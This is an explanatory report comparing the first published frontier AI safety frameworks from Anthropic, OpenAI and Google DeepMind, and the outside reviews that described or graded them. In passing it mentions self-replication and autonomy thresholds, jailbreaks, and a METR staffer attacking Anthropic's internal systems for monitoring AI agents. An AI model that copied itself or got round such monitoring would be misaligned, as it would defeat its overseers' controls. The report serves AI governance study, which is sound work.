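# Published Comparative Reviews and Ratings of the First Frontier AI Safety Policies

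## What were the first three safety frameworks, and who compared them?

A safety framework, sometimes called a frontier safety policy, is an AI company's published policy for finding, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework (PF) in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. No law required any of them. Over the following months, several outside organisations compared the frameworks, some to list what they share and others to grade them.

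The idea came from outside the companies. Anthropic (2023) credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and to ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the nonprofit METR. METR advised on one of the texts it went on to review.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. OpenAI uses the word for economic damage on the same scale, or for severe harm or death for many people. Google DeepMind writes of "severe" risks instead. Other policies cover bias, misinformation and other everyday harms of chatbots.

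### How a framework works

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a safety framework into four parts: identifying how a model could lead to catastrophe, assessing what a given model can do, setting safety measures for each level of ability, and holding the company to its own rules (governance).

In practice, this works as an if-then rule. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability that would be too dangerous without better protection. It then tests its models for the ability, ideally using versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, because a thief or a determined user could remove the refusals. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the matching mitigation, which may be security for the model's weights (the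 numbers that make up a trained model, and all anyone needs to run a copy) or a safeguard on use, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. If the mitigation is not ready, the company holds back the release or pauses training until it is.

Models must then be tested before they reach the threshold, which is difficult because they grow in jumps and thorough tests take time. In its first policy, Anthropic undertook to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It aimed to set its tests to trigger a sixfold increase short of the real danger. A model that falls just short of triggering the tests could therefore grow fourfold before the next round and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. This margin depends on how good the tests are, and Anthropic concedes that nobody can yet put a true upper bound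 on what a generative model can do.

A second weakness is that each developer sets its own "acceptable" level of risk because, as Alaga and colleagues point out, no universal standard exists. A reviewer therefore has to judge separately whether the company is likely to follow its rule and whether the rule would protect anyone if it did.

### The three first versions

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no catastrophic risk, such as a system that only plays chess. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous ability, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 there. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself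 and survive unaided. The test for the second condition is a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a counterfeit of Anthropic's own service that steals customers' access keys. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and it reaches ASL-3 if it passes half the tasks. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its weights well enough that non-state attackers would probably fail to steal them. It could deploy the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause scaling whenever its safety measures fell behind, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards disaster.

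OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades risks rather than models. It covers four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each is graded low, medium, high or critical. In the CBRN category, a model rates medium if it helps experts make a known weapon more easily, high if it gives the same help to someone with an introductory biology course, and critical if it gives that help to anyone. OpenAI grades each category twice, once on the most dangerous version of the model it can produce and once with safeguards in place. The first grade determines how much security the weights need, while the second must be medium or below for OpenAI to deploy the model and high or below to develop it further. A Preparedness team runs the tests, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a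 delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Aleksander Madry, then head of preparedness, told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) that "we really need to have science", but the framework describes its own thresholds as speculative, and its sample scorecard has the letter X in place of test results.

Google DeepMind built its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). For each domain, it traced the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then set the CCL at the minimum capability a model would need to cause it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) has seven CCLs in four domains: one for autonomy, two for biosecurity, two for cybersecurity, and two for machine learning research, the higher of which is the ability to fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.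 "Early warning evaluations" are meant to flag a model before it reaches a CCL. The framework also sets out five security levels and four deployment levels but does not yet match them to CCLs. Google DeepMind left that for later and promised to draw up a response plan when a model triggers an early warning. If the mitigations are not ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. In the company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) call the framework exploratory and aim to have it running by early 2025. The risk that a model itself acts against people, as opposed to people misusing it, appears only on the list of future work.

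The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that OpenAI's scores and Google DeepMind's levels apply to individual capabilities, while Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are broader. An ASL applies to a whole model, and one dangerous capability is enough to trigger the full set of measures.

The mitigations differ at least as much. Anthropic mostly named the measures in advance. OpenAI named the result it wanted, a grade of medium, but did not specify how to reach it, so its approach relies heavily on the second measurement to confirm that the safeguards reduce a high risk. Google DeepMind listed measures without tying them to particular dangers. Readers who care most about specific promises could easily prefer a different framework from readers who care most about outcomes.

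OpenAI planned to run tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. These intervals need to be compared with care, because a wide interval with a wide safety buffer can be as safe as a narrow interval with a narrow buffer. Only Anthropic gave a figure for its buffer.

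### Which text a reviewer had in hand

| Date | Version |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, PF (Beta) |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind, FSF 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 |

OpenAI's beta and Google DeepMind's first version stayed in force through the end of 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) is dated 4 February 2025. Only Anthropic's policy changed while reviewers were reviewing it.

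The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it requires. The two thresholds are the ability to give significant help with CBRN weapons to people with a basic technical background, and the ability to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. Self-replication, which was a trigger for ASL-3 in 2023, no longer has its own threshold. The two-to-eight-hour tasks remain as a checkpoint on the way to automated research, but they now test software engineering. Cyberattacks moved to a list of abilities under study, without a fixed threshold. Elapsed time now triggers a full round of tests after six months instead of three. If ASL-3 safeguards are necessary but not ready, Anthropic must now act promptly to reduce interim risk to an acceptable level, instead of pausing training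 and analysing the model as the first version required.

Dates matter when two reviews disagree about Anthropic, because some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of its policy. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes RSP 1.0, and the November edition quotes RSP 2.0. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, released its first ratings on 2 October, thirteen days before RSP 2.0 took effect. The Future of Life Institute's index came out eight weeks after RSP 2.0 took effect, on 11 December, according to the United Nations University.

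### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary pledges, which broadened interest in safety frameworks beyond the first three companies. The sixteen included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

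Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and state what the company would do if it reached one. In the extreme, a company that could not bring a risk below its threshold was not to develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and the framework.

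The pledges leave companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own threshold for "intolerable" risk, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of sharing it. There is no penalty for breaking the pledges. However, they do require that it be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, so a company whose thresholds are too vague to assess has not met its pledge.

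Alaga and colleagues counted thirteen more frameworks due by February 2025. The companies writing them had only four earlier ones to copy from, the first three and one from the coding start-up Magic in July 2024. Weaknesses in the early texts were likely to spread unless outsiders pointed them out before the deadline. Alaga and colleagues add three other reasons to judge the frameworks: public grades might push companies to compete on safety, regulators may one day have to assess such documents and could use the practice, and without outside checks a company can claim that its framework is better than it is.

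### The reviewers

METR's review describes what the three frameworks contain under eight shared themes, with excerpts from each, but does not rate them. This kind of review is easy to verify and hard to dispute, but it can make the frameworks look more alike than they are because it focuses on what they share.

Other reviewers checked the companies against an outside standard. The earliest such review used 42 recommended practices for frontier AI safety, in nine categories, which the British government published on 27 October 2023. Six leading companies released statements of their safety policies the same day, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues went through the statements practice by practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no framework yet, so the review covered what the companies said about their safety work in general. The result of such a review depends heavily on the standard,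 because a company can do badly by omitting a practice that matters little for catastrophic risk.

The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research organisation, published a critical article, *Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?* METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, summarises the article's complaints as underspecified risk thresholds and mitigations that are not conservative enough.

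A rating also gives each company or framework a score or grade. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the research institute where Alaga and colleagues work, supplied a rubric with grades from A to F but tried it only on invented examples. SaferAI gave real companies numerical scores. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, that the purpose was to set a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk.

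The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, produced the broadest review. For its *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven outside experts, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded six companies, including Meta, xAI and Zhipu, which had published no framework at the time. "Safety Frameworks" is one of six categories, alongside others such as current harms and transparency. The overall grade is for the company, so the panel's assessment of a framework is found in that one category.

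## What did METR find the three frameworks to have in common?

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* on 29 August 2024, when most companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had not yet published a framework. METR quoted the three existing detailed frameworks to show what such a document could look like.

Quotations fill most of the document's 22 pages. METR sorted the frameworks' contents into eight themes: the dangers they cover, model weight security, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting, full elicitation of a model's abilities during tests, the timing of tests, accountability, and updates to the framework. For each theme, METR gives a short definition and some background, mostly from published research, then quotes passages from the frameworks with page numbers. It rarely comments on how the passages differ.

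METR's excerpts support the claim that the three frameworks cover common subject matter, since all three companies appear under all eight themes. The excerpts differ much more in what each company has committed to do.

METR's definitions describe the halting clauses as "commitments" and the timing rules as "requirements", but the accountability clauses only as "exploratory intentions". Each label covers all three companies, so it is often too strong for one company's policy and too weak for another's.

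### METR's own position

METR had a stake in the idea it was describing. In the March 2025 edition, METR writes that it introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy in 2023, which matches the credit Anthropic gave to ARC Evals. It has also written sample frameworks, including one for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier, and offers to support companies considering their own policies. METR has also continued to work with Anthropic. In 2026 it published outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

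None of this makes the excerpts less accurate, but the absence of criticism does not imply approval, and METR warns against reading it that way. In a notice on its index of published policies, METR states that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and that it hopes easier access will lead to more comparison and critique. The same notice appears in *Published company policies*, a later version of the index. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, METR calls the document "descriptive, not prescriptive".

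### The dangers covered

METR lists four dangerous abilities under its first theme. For each company, the table below gives the lowest level in the August 2024 excerpts that would call for stronger safeguards.

| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks | "High": someone with basic training can make a known threat, or an expert can make a new one | A non-expert can make a known threat, or an expert can make a new one |
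| Cyberattacks | No excerpt | "High": finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets unaided | Fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations, or lets an amateur carry out severe attacks |
| Self-replication | Passes half of a set of tasks | "Critical": survives and replicates profitably with minimal instruction | Acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware |
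| Automated AI research | No excerpt | "High": does open-ended, new machine learning work on production code | Significantly speeds up research at a leading lab, for instance by tripling algorithmic progress |

METR quotes excerpts for ten of the twelve cells, but in its summary it attributes all four abilities to "each framework", which is more than the excerpts support. In the main text, METR more carefully writes that each company gives examples of tests either in its policy or in a model card, the technical document released with a model. Anthropic's first policy mentions cyberattacks in a passage that METR files under biological weapons, but only to say that Anthropic expects to work with cyber experts on threat models and tests. METR quotes nothing from Anthropic on automated AI research.

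The three companies' policies are most alike on biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set almost the same two thresholds, one for helping novices with known threats and one for helping experts with new ones. Anthropic set a more general threshold and was still developing the tests for it with outside experts.

The companies, however, set different thresholds for self-replication. Anthropic treated early signs of it as grounds for its next safety level. OpenAI treated the full ability as the top of its scale, and would rate a model that could rent a server and complete a small freelance job only "medium", a grade at which it allows release. METR's layout makes this difference somewhat harder to see. OpenAI has a single scale for autonomy, but METR quotes the two lower grades under self-replication and the two upper grades under AI research, so the grade at which OpenAI would restrict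 a self-replicating model appears under AI research.

A list of common elements also leaves out anything that appears in only one framework. OpenAI graded persuasion as one of its four categories of catastrophic risk, but the August 2024 list omits it because the other two frameworks did not cover it. Someone using the list as a template for a new framework would not have been prompted to consider persuasion.

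### Security and safeguards

All three companies promise better protection for more dangerous models. METR summarises the security clauses as commitments to prevent theft by "increasingly sophisticated adversaries", which describes Anthropic's text best. Anthropic promised to withstand opportunistic attackers at its current level. At the next level, it promised that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. An outside security firm could, in principle, test a company against such a standard.

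OpenAI's passage doesn't specify an attacker. Once a model reaches "high" risk before safeguards, OpenAI promises security designed to stop anyone from bypassing its controls by stealing the model. It says this "might require" measures such as restricting access to a short list of named people. Google DeepMind lists concrete measures for each of its five security levels. At the highest level, staff generally cannot access the weights, even with a colleague's approval. Google DeepMind had not yet matched the levels to capabilities, so it did not say when it would apply these measures.

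The safeguards on deployment follow a similar pattern. Anthropic would require automated detection of misuse and a maximum time for responding to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). It would also have experts attack every form in which it offers the model, including its fine-tuning service. OpenAI lists options, including refusals, removing dangerous material from the training data and releasing the model only to trusted users. It notes that restricting access in this way might be enough by itself to reduce a "high" risk to "medium", so OpenAI could in principle meet its standard without changing the model.

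Google DeepMind has four deployment levels, which it calls illustrative. At the third, the company must set a target for how well its safeguards resist attack and show before release that it has met the target. It must base the target on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. At the fourth, it must be highly confident that nobody can reach the dangerous ability, and it concedes that how to achieve this is an open research problem.

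METR adds that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the model weights secure. A framework with strong safeguards but vague security commitments therefore offers less protection than it appears to.

### When a company must stop

The clauses on halting matter most for whether a framework can constrain the company that wrote it. METR describes them in its firmest terms, as commitments to stop deploying and, if necessary, to halt development when a model gains dangerous abilities before the safeguards are ready. The three excerpts support this description to very different degrees.

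Anthropic backed its promise to pause by also promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. The financial promise matters because a company that cannot survive a pause will find reasons to avoid it.

OpenAI tied the decision to its grades instead. A model on course for "critical" needs enough safeguards to lower its grade to "high" by the time it would reach "critical". In the meantime, OpenAI may continue work that makes the model safer, but it may continue work that makes the model more capable only if it can reasonably assure itself that this is safe. OpenAI assigns the grade itself, so how strict the clause is depends on how strictly OpenAI grades.

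Google DeepMind may respond to an early warning with "additional protocols" instead of a pause. This is arguably reasonable, since a more precise test may show that the danger is still some way off. The stated purpose of the protocols is to ensure that no model reaches a critical level without appropriate security. But the company could respond to every warning without pausing anything and still comply with its framework.

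METR counts all three frameworks as setting conditions for halting, but only Anthropic's would definitely halt training in the following case. Suppose a model could help someone with an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon, and the company's security was not ready. Under Anthropic's first policy, the model would almost certainly count as ASL-3, and Anthropic would have to pause training until its security caught up. OpenAI would grade the model "high" and could not release it until safeguards brought the grade down to "medium", but could keep developing it. OpenAI promised to have stronger security in place by that point, but the excerpts contain no rule that training stops if it does not. Google DeepMind could pause or look for a more precise test.

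### Drawing out what a model can do

None of these rules works if the tests miss the dangerous ability. Eliciting a capability means getting the best performance from a model that its developer can. METR explains that an ordinary test can understate what a model can do because refusals can hide an ability, and because fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing time per question, and tools such as web search or code execution can all raise performance after training. A developer can remove the refusals and also train a test version specifically for the dangerous task.

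OpenAI promised to test the worst case it knows of, including versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse with no safeguards in place. Anthropic promised to use techniques close to its best. It also noted that models are hard to test during training, before the fine-tuning that brings out much of their ability, but committed to fine-tune and test unfinished models anyway. Google DeepMind wrote one sentence on the subject, saying it was working to equip its testers with state-of-the-art techniques. METR calls this theme "intentions", which describes Google DeepMind's statement fairly but understates what OpenAI and Anthropic promised.

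### How often the companies test

The intervals between tests are the one place where all three companies gave numbers. The number of complete steps in an *F*-fold increase in effective compute, with a retest after every *k*-fold step, is log *F* / log *k*, rounded down. For a 16-fold increase this gives:

| Company | Retest after | Complete steps | Tests fall at | Growth since last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
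| OpenAI | 2x | 4 | 2x, 4x, 8x, 16x | None |
| Anthropic | 4x | 2 | 4x, 16x | None |
| Google DeepMind | 6x | 1 | 6x | 2.7x |

A 16-fold increase makes Google DeepMind's testing look less frequent than it is, because it falls between two tests. After a 36-fold increase, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would each have tested twice and OpenAI five times. After a thousandfold increase, OpenAI would have tested nine times, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind three. OpenAI's schedule is about twice as dense as Anthropic's over any range, while the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. SaferAI later argued for the twofold interval.

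The companies may also measure effective compute differently, so a fourfold increase at one may not equal a fourfold increase at another. In the passages that METR quotes, Anthropic defines effective compute as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training methods, and tracks it through performance measures such as the model's error in predicting text. Google DeepMind combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number, and estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. (This fits the common practice of growing the model and its dataset in proportion, which makes compute rise with the square of model size. The square root of six is about 2.45.) OpenAI gives no definition in its excerpt.

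Google DeepMind also specified that its early warning tests should raise the alarm if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. This makes the difficulty designing the tests rather than scheduling them, and an outsider cannot judge the design without a figure for the safety buffer.

METR's evidence does not support its further claim that all three frameworks require tests at regular intervals, as well as after growth in compute, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation. Anthropic's three-month rule fits the claim. Google DeepMind's three months are "of fine-tuning progress", which is not quite the same as three calendar months. OpenAI gave no interval. It promised to test "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, before, during and after training. Taken at face value, this is the strictest promise of the three, but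 it sets no deadline after which a missing test would break it.

### Audits and updates

The companies rank in a different order on accountability. OpenAI made the firmest commitment, promising that qualified, independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The commitment is weaker because OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group sets the audit schedule, although the company's leadership or board can also request an audit. Anthropic wrote that external audits should help verify safety measures at a lab operating at ASL-4, a level it had not yet defined. Google DeepMind said it would "explore" how to involve independent third parties and was considering when to alert outside bodies that a model had triggered a warning.

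Of the three statements on oversight, one is a commitment, one is a commitment to act later, and one is a plan to consider acting. METR's phrase "exploratory intentions" describes Google DeepMind's statement exactly. But METR's summary, which says the frameworks "include intentions to explore" oversight, omits OpenAI's statement that its results "will be audited".

The companies agree most fully on the last theme, that they will change their frameworks. Google DeepMind expected its text to "evolve substantially". OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was almost certainly incomplete and that it would keep refining its thresholds. Anthropic required its board to approve changes and promised to publish them before they took effect. A fixed framework would have been worse, given how little anyone knew about these risks. But the companies can also change every other clause, including the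 ones about halting.

METR also places Anthropic's emergency exception under this theme. Anthropic could use the exception only in consultation with governments, and would make its case to the public as far as possible. The exception is the main qualification to Anthropic's promise to pause, but it does not appear in the excerpts on halting.

### From three companies to twelve

METR updated the document in November 2024, after Anthropic had replaced its policy. The new edition still covered three companies and eight themes. It added an Anthropic excerpt on cyberattacks, taken from the company's new list of abilities under study.

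METR made larger revisions in its March 2025 edition. By then, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve had published frameworks that METR considered worth comparing. These were the first three companies and nine others: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR split the halting theme into separate elements for deployment and development, bringing the total to nine. It also counted for the first time how many frameworks contained each element, and repeated the count in the December 2025 edition.

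| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security of model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation | 7 | 7 |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updates to the framework | 12 | 12 |

Using the count as a score would be a mistake, because METR derived the elements from the first three frameworks and then looked for them in the other nine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore have all nine elements more or less by construction, and a newcomer could match them but not do better. The pattern among the newcomers is still informative. Every company reserves the right to update its framework, and nearly all write something about security. The elements most often missing are a condition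 for halting development and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities, which are also the ones that could cost a company the most.

Some entries changed between the two editions because METR read a framework differently, not because the company revised it. In December, Cohere gained an entry for deployment safeguards, although METR was still quoting the first published version of Cohere's framework. METR had to judge whether each passage was enough to count, and it set a low bar. It counts Nvidia as having a condition for halting development because Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It counts xAI as having a condition for halting deployment because xAI will release a model only if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Nvidia's sentence gives no criterion to check, while xAI's rule is narrow but could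 be checked by anyone with access to the questions.

The first three frameworks had also changed, and the later excerpts show that a company's commitments can change considerably while it remains in the table. Anthropic had narrowed its commitment to halt. In the version that METR quotes in December 2025, Anthropic may use interim measures if the full ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, and it pauses training only if a new model is at least as capable as one that already needs ASL-3 security and that security is not in place. OpenAI now commits to halting further development of a model with "critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. For halting deployment, though, METR cites a passage on OpenAI's procedure, under which an internal group may find the safeguards insufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which can include accepting the remaining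 risk.

The December 2025 excerpts no longer include Google DeepMind's language about putting work on hold. Instead, they give examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable, such as when security is adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or when the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. METR counts these examples under both halting elements.

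OpenAI and Anthropic had swapped positions on audits. OpenAI would now work with outside testers "when available and feasible" if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing. Anthropic would commission a third-party review about once a year to check whether it had followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

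Most of the testing intervals had also disappeared. Of the first three companies, only Anthropic still has a compute multiple in the December excerpts, and it is still four. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now tie their assessments to new releases and significant changes in capability. Naver, the South Korean internet company, uses Google DeepMind's original formula and aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

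METR's account of the risks changed over the same period. In August 2024, METR wrote that language models could give detailed advice on biological weapons but were not substantially more useful than a search engine. By March 2025, it had removed that comparison and cited OpenAI's findings that some OpenAI models had reached "medium" risk and that a pre-safeguard version of another was close to giving novices meaningful help with known threats. METR also moved self-replication from the most common dangers to those that only some companies test for, alongside persuasion.

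The December 2025 edition compares the companies' frameworks with the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, neither of which existed when the first edition came out. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Signatories to the Code commit to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. METR quotes nothing comparable from the California law. On halting deployment, it cites a duty to describe how the company reviews its safeguards before release, and on halting development, it cites no California provision. METR cautions that a gap between a company's framework and these rules does not necessarily mean the company is breaking them, since it may keep separate compliance documents or fall outside the rules' scope.

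The December edition quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. METR's index has since moved on to version 3.1.

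## By what standards can a safety framework be graded?

A grader can check a safety framework against a list of recommended practices, or try to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe. Checking a list is quick, and two careful people will usually reach similar results, but a company can follow every practice on the list and still run an unacceptable risk. Whether the framework would work matters more, but there is very little evidence for judging that.

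### The British list

Two early reviews used the same list of 42 practices, the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The government published it five days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The table below breaks the practices down by category.

| Category | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Prepare to pause if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready |
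| Model evaluations and red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 4 | Let independent evaluators test models before release |
| Reporting and information sharing | 3 | Give details of a model to government before training it |
| Security controls | 8 | Guard against insiders |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | 3 | Publish a clear process for outsiders to report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks |
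| Research on risks | 4 | Conduct research to advance AI safety |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | 6 | Prepare to withdraw a model quickly |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Check training data for material that could give a model dangerous abilities |

Only the first category describes a safety framework, with its thresholds, safeguards and pauses. The government wanted thresholds precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also recommended lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early, and conceded that no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably. Some of the other 35 practices, such as securing model weights, are safeguards that a framework would use, while others, such as watermarking, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

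The government called the document a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and did not intend the list as a marking scheme. It told readers not to treat the document as policy that companies must enact, and warned that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable. It had taken advice from outside bodies, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, and had shown the document to the companies before publishing it.

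### Scoring the companies' statements

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, graded companies against the UK Government's list of practices. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published the results in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* four days after the list came out. Fifteen people, including academics, regulation experts and technical researchers, scored each company's statement. A company got two points for meeting a practice, one for "maybe" meeting it and none for failing, so the maximum was 84. At least two people assigned and checked every score. The group also put its spreadsheet online so that readers could enter their own scores.

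| Company | Score | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Data input controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | No published scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | No published scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | F | Security of model weights; misuse |

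(The UK Government also published a statement from a seventh company, Inflection, which the review did not score.)

Anthropic did best on responsible capability scaling because it was the only company with a published policy. OpenAI had announced a team to write one, but had not made clear whether the policy would include thresholds, safeguards for each threshold and preparations to pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were scored before they had published frameworks, which both did within seven months of the review.

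The percentages are less informative than they look. Google DeepMind's 75% is 63 points and OpenAI's 74% is about 62, a difference of one "maybe". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that no company meets more than 82% of the practices, but 82% is Anthropic's share of the available points. With 69 points, Anthropic could have clearly met between 27 and 34 of the 42 practices. The minimum, 64% of the practices, applies if the other 15 were all "maybe".

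The bigger problem is the equal weighting. The seven scaling practices account for only 14 of the 84 points, so a company with no thresholds, no safeguards tied to them and no plan to pause could lose all 14 and still score 83%, one percentage point more than Anthropic. Preparing to pause is worth as much as doing safety research. All six companies did safety research, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that they all passed because the practice was defined too vaguely. By contrast, no company had invited outsiders to examine its training data or had prepared to withdraw a model quickly in response to serious misuse.

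The scores also measure how well a company answered the government's request, which isn't the same as how it behaves. Anthropic lost most of its points on data because it seems to have read the question as being about its users' data and so said nothing about its training data. Its score would be the same whether it had audited its training data carefully or not at all.

*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that none of the companies' policies came close to adequate, though some were much better than others. It found most of the government's requests fine but independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". That verdict doesn't contradict Anthropic's 82%, because the commentary assesses whether the policies are enough to deal with the danger, while the score measures how fully Anthropic covered the government's requests.

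### A closer reading of Anthropic's policy

In March 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied the same guidance in more detail in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). They covered only Anthropic's first policy and used only the section on responsible capability scaling, which they broke down into 27 more concrete practices. Four researchers each picked six practices without which they thought any such policy would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. They kept the eight that at least half of them had picked and merged two on thresholds, leaving seven. They gave no scores.

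| Practice | Verdict on Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Good combination of forecasts and tests, but tests can understate what a model can do |
| Monitor models during development and after release | Fairly strong during training, limited to automated detection afterwards |
| Set and define risk thresholds | Too vague to verify, and probably too high |
| Proceed only with safeguards in place | Strong, though short on detail about misuse |
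| Tell the government when a model crosses a threshold | Almost nothing |
| Prepare to pause | Strong, and other companies should copy it |
| Let outsiders verify | Starts too late |

Selecting practices by importance avoids much of the problem with equal weighting, because watermarks can no longer make up for a missing threshold. It also gives a less favourable view of Anthropic. Responsible capability scaling was Anthropic's strongest area in the Leverhulme review, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues read the same guidance and policy more closely and found serious gaps in three of the seven practices they considered essential. However, the selection rests on the judgement of four colleagues at one institute, and others might have chosen differently.

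Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticized Anthropic's policy on government reporting, and their criticism is easy to check. The policy mentioned consulting governments only in connection with its emergency exception, and it did not commit Anthropic to telling a government that one of its own models had become dangerous. The reviewers recommended a duty to report at ASL-3 or ASL-4.

They wanted external audits to start at ASL-3 rather than ASL-4, as Anthropic planned, and wanted auditors to verify the results of individual tests. Anthropic had promised to work with outside experts on designing the tests, but an expert who helps design a good test can't tell from that whether the company ran it properly.

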